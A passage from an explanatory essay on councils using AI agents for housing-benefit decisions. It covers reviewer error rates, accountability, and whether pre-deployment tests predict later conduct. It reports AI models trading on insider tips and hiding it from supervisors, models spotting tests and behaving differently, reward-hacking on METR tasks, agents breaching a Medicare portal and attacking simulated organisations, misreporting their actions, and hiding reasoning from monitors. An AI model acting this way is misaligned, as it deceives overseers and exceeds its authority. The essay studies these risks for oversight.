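0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50),

or 46% to 74%. If the agent makes 200 real errors in 10,000 cases, about 80 would get past her, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 107. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 370 planted errors, so a small council might have to combine the results of several reviewers.

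The estimate of 80 also assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose 30 of the planted errors were arithmetic mistakes, of which she found 28, and 20 were summaries that left out a letter, of which she found two. Her catch rate is still 60%. But if 150 of the agent's 200 real errors are omitted letters and 50 are arithmetic mistakes, she will miss about 138. The council should therefore copy its planted errors from mistakes the agent has made, including those that tenants uncovered on appeal. It should also plant only a few, because if a tenth of all files contained one, reviewers would see far more errors than usual and would probably look harder.

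A reviewer can also introduce errors, which this test doesn't measure. If she wrongly changes just 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, she creates 98 new mistakes. With the 80 she misses, that makes 178 mistakes, hardly better than the 200 the agent would have made alone. The council should therefore also have somebody recheck a sample of the decisions she changed.

The council would need a randomised trial to find out whether an agent and a reviewer together do better than officials alone. *Better Together?* (2025) describes one in child protection, in which social workers saw an algorithm's risk scores only for randomly chosen households. The researchers could then compare the decisions made with and without the scores, and what happened to the children. The council could do the same by hiding the agent's recommendation for a random half of its claims.

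### Whether final review can carry accountability

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that human review would not be enough even if reviewers caught every error, because many troubling outcomes occur when a system works exactly as designed. By the time an official sees a recommendation, somebody has already chosen what the system should optimise, which data it uses and which trade-offs are acceptable. Santoro calls it an "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to the visible outcome and ignore these earlier choices.

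Santoro imagines a city that uses one system to manage infrastructure, electricity prices and police patrols. Investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. Police record more incidents where the system sends more patrols, so it sends still more to those areas. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer would have no particular reason to reject it. Residents complain to their elected representatives, but no official can fully explain how the system resolved its trade-offs.

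Robodebt is a real example of the same problem. An official who checked only the arithmetic would have approved unlawful debts. Testing officials with planted errors would not have helped either, because whoever planted the errors would have treated the averaging rule as correct.

Santoro therefore recommends that governments specify, before they use a system, what it may optimise, what data it may use, when it may act alone, and what should trigger a new review or a shutdown. Elected officials would have to approve the trade-offs openly, such as the one between the speed of repairs and equal treatment of neighbourhoods.

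Supporters of human review can accept nearly all of this and still want a reviewer. In the council's case, the reviewer corrects about 120 of the agent's 200 errors, and some of the affected tenants would otherwise lose their homes. Santoro's own proposals include thresholds that trigger human review and limits on fully automated decisions where the stakes are high. Reviewers can also help reveal a bad design if somebody counts the decisions they overturn. If 15 of the 20 refusals overturned in a month concern seasonal workers, there is probably a problem with the council's policy or its agent.

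Santoro is more persuasive about who should answer for the errors that remain. Passi and Singh warn that reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. If the council knows that its reviewer misses 40% of errors, it can't fairly blame her personally for each of the 80 she misses. The managers who chose the agent, set her time for each claim and accepted her catch rate should have to explain those choices to the tenants.

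## Whether tests before use predict conduct afterwards

A council that has measured its agent's error rate still has to assume that the rate will stay about the same after launch. The rate could change for several reasons. The council may have tested the agent on tidy old files and then connected it to a live inbox. The model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, or it may have found a way to score well without doing the task. The supplier may have changed the model since the test. The 3/*n* rule for clean test runs assumes that none of these things has happened.

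### Insider trading in a simulated firm

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-4 the role of an investment manager at a fictional firm. It received an insider tip and had to report its trades to its supervisor. Nobody told it to lie, but it often traded on the tip and left the tip out of its report. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study matters now mainly because other researchers have reused its test.

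Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the experimenters supplied the role and the goal, so the study doesn't show that the model came up with the deceit itself. A person who reads out a misleading script also deceives the listener, but somebody else devised the deception. This is a fair objection to claims about what models want, but it matters much less to a brokerage, which would be in trouble with the regulator either way, and Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can do harm. Shkolnikov also notes that how often GPT-4 made the illegal trade varied greatly with how strongly its instructions discouraged it. A test under one set of instructions may therefore be a poor predictor of conduct under another.

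In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the test on seven newer models that anyone can download. Each agent saw a public recommendation to hold a share and a private tip about a merger. The researchers tried four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", and five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the firm's survival. They ran each combination 100 times per model. They also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one gathered information, another recommended a trade and the third decided.

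| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded, hid the reason and kept up the deception when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

In runs with an illegal trade, the deception lasted through questioning about 88% of the time for single agents and 91% for teams. Working in a team therefore mainly made the trade more likely and had little effect on the deception that followed. A broker that tested one agent and then deployed three together would have had about twice as many illegal trades as it expected.

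These percentages are not estimates of how often a commercial trading agent would break the law, because the researchers chose several of the conditions to provoke misconduct, and all seven models date from early 2025 or before. In the same study, training the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, reduced the teams' rate of illegal trades from 68% to 37%, which is encouraging evidence that results can carry over from one setting to another.

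### Models that recognise a test

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which records came from tests. Given one test record and one real record picked at random, the models would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

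The researchers asked the models directly, so the results show only that models can recognise tests when asked. Other evidence suggests that models also mention being tested without prompting, and more often as training proceeds. In September 2025 the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counts based on what models write probably understate recognition, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

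Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or removed its internal signals of being tested. A model might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that this recognition has several separate dimensions, and that a safety claim based on test scores can mislead unless it specifies which dimension the researchers measured.

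Suppose an agent oversteps its authority in 5% of real tasks but in only 0.5% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%,

less than a third of the true rate. Running 10,000 more tests of the same kind would only give the council a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often. A council can reduce this problem by testing with real material, such as a shadow run on today's claims, which gives the agent fewer signs that its answers won't count. The council would have to make sure that nothing in the agent's instructions or tools revealed this.

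### High scores without the task

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, usually reports a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It estimates this from more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR (2026) could not get a reliable estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model obtained the expected answer instead of working it out.

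| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

A company that wants to know whether the model will do the work as asked should count cheating as failure, but one that wants to know what the model could achieve if it ignored the rules might learn more from the highest figure. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other test results and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

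The same thing could happen in a benefits office without anyone noticing. Suppose a council tests an agent on old housing claims, and some of the files still contain the original decision letter. An agent that copies the letter will agree with the officials every time. New claims have no letter to copy, so those results won't predict how well the agent decides them. The council should remove such letters, and a person should check how the agent reached a sample of its answers, both correct and wrong. METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

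### Models that change after approval

Even a perfect test applies only to the model tested. Facchini (2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*) tested how long such results last by having models decide how much to invest in a start-up, using the same pitch but varying the founder's name and university. The study used 248,400 requests over 13 months, beginning with four models in September 2025.

A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four models still available in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Suppliers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. In New York City, by contrast, an employer can rely on a bias audit of its hiring software for up to a year.

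GPT-4.1 also gave different results under the same dated name. In 2025 it invested about €17,000 more in founders from elite universities than in otherwise identical founders from less prestigious ones. In 2026 the gap was about €13,000, and a preference for founders with French names over those with white American names had disappeared. Facchini measured nine such effects, and together they changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005), though no single change passed the strictest statistical test. Facchini repeated the experiment five weeks later and found no detectable change. This is reasonably good evidence that something changed over the year, but it doesn't show what the supplier did, and the 2025 records lack the supplier's own label for the model that answered.

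The four suppliers' newer models all differed from the ones they replaced. With DeepSeek's newer model, the gap between founders from elite universities and other founders in the chance of getting any money rose from 7 percentage points to 33. Among founders who received money, however, the advantage of an elite university fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an auditor who looked only at those amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk.

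Founders from elite universities still received more in all 16 of Facchini's runs, across five suppliers. A council could reasonably expect a bias this common to persist after an update, but it would still have to measure its size again.

Other studies have found that a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations with ChatGPT-5 reversed between two tests two months apart. The supplier could start using that name for a newer version without telling anyone. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the supplier, but a single failure could also be chance.

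Customers usually can't check whether the model they are using is the one that was tested. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine suppliers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in the supplier's safety report. One DeepSeek model name covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Such a check is probably technically feasible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, which lets customers tell whether it has changed.

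### Agents that exceeded their authority

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating the agent at the time, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, so the evaluation itself affected a real government system. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor.

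Disclosure was slow at almost every stage. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had noted the incident internally by 12 August, eight weeks after it happened. The company emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day, but the news did not reach the prime minister's office until nine days after the email.

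OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and had learned that it was better to report with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

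The UK AI Security Institute has looked for this kind of conduct in simulations, and reported that 10 runs in a set of 122 included unsanctioned actions. At that rate, about 8%, a tester who tried only 20 runs would have an 18% chance of seeing none. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the institute also found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attack simulated organisations outside its task. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so these rates don't apply directly to the public version, but they do show that a more capable successor can be worse at staying within its authority.

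### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's own tests found the same problem in the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and this time the company shelved the model before release. It announced the decision on 28 September, ahead of a launch planned for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

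This is good evidence that tests before release can work. The tests measured the conduct that matters most when an agent acts alone and compared the new model with its predecessor, and the company called off a launch because of the results. The difficulties described above also weaken a good result more than a bad one, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test can pass and then misbehave at work. A bad result is harder to dismiss, since the model misbehaved even though it may have known that someone was watching. Some models, however, might misbehave in a test because they think a simulation is harmless.

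The case is much weaker evidence of how many problems the tests miss. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which press reports did not identify. Outsiders therefore can't judge how large the decline was or what standard OpenAI requires a model to meet. OpenAI had also trained the model to give up less easily on hard tasks, and Jain said it was difficult to make an agent persist through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A buyer would recognise this trade-off, because a council that complains about an agent asking too many questions is in effect asking for a model more like the one OpenAI shelved.

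### Independent evaluators inside companies

One proposed remedy is to put independent evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see training records and internal incidents as well as the finished model. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives the best argument for this. METR found some of the model's misconduct reassuring, because the model was fairly open about it and OpenAI had detected and reported it. A future model that showed much less misconduct might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR writes that ordinary testing before release can't distinguish between these, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

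Access alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluator inside a company would need a right to publish its conclusions and a contract that the company can't end because it dislikes them.

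Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine suppliers had terms that prohibit or may discourage independent testing. They propose legal protection for tests done in good faith.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitoring after approval can catch what the tests missed, but it helps only if somebody acts on it quickly. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in less than a third of that time. An alert should therefore automatically halt any agent that can place orders or move money, and people can then decide whether to restart it.

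One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Developers can spoil this by penalising suspicious reasoning during training, because the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. METR praises OpenAI for not doing so, but OpenAI has reported that its newest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor. If that continues, METR's reassurance about visible misconduct will be weaker for each new model. A council should in any case rely more on what its agent does, because ordinary software can count refusals, changed records and attempts to use forbidden tools whether or not the model's reasoning is readable.

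Incident reports let other people learn from a failure. A hospital that uses a model would want to know that the same model had entered a government system without permission, even if nobody was hurt. The Australian government is considering making such reports compulsory, and OpenAI told the hearing that it would support this. In the Medicare case, a law requiring a report within three days of discovery would have helped only partly. The agency would have heard in mid-August instead of September, still about eight weeks after the breach. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, so a reporting rule should also require companies to look for incidents.

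OpenAI appears to have improved since. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that an alarm now sounds if a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not, and that the company had told the government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 12 weeks. But these are the company's own statements, and a report of one incident doesn't show how many others the alarm missed.

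### Approval that lapses when the model changes

The most direct way to handle version changes is to end an approval when the model changes. Facchini recommends that every response identify the exact version that produced it, and that a change of model require a new audit. But if every small change cancelled an approval, users would be testing constantly and might put off an update that fixed a security fault.

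Abraham and Bucknall therefore suggest matching the response to the change. A large shift in what a model can do or refuses to do would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require the supplier to update its documentation. If the supplier changed a part of the system around the model, such as the standing instructions or a safety filter, it would have to disclose this within a fixed time. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and accept that suppliers might learn to keep a model's answers steady on the reference questions while other answers drift.

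A council doesn't have to wait for suppliers to agree to this. It could keep 500 old claims and run them through the agent every week. Some answers will differ each time by chance. In research cited by *A Calibrated Instrument*, models disagreed with their own earlier answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If the council's agent normally changes its answer on 3% of the claims, about 15 will differ in an ordinary week, with a standard deviation of

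√(500 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 3.8.

The council could suspend its approval whenever 27 or more answers differ, which would rarely happen by chance. If an update raised the rate of changed answers to 8%, about 40 would differ, and the check would catch the increase in roughly 99% of weeks.

The test would be much worse at catching a change that affects only a few people. If five of the 500 claims come from seasonal workers and an update reverses all five decisions, the total rises from about 15 to 20, and the council will probably notice nothing. The council should include many more such claims than their share of the caseload and count them separately. It should also replace some of the claims from time to time, in case they end up in a supplier's training data.

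If the council had kept no officials to take over, a two-week retest at 200 claims a week would leave 400 tenants waiting, and the council would be under great pressure to approve the new model before testing was finished.
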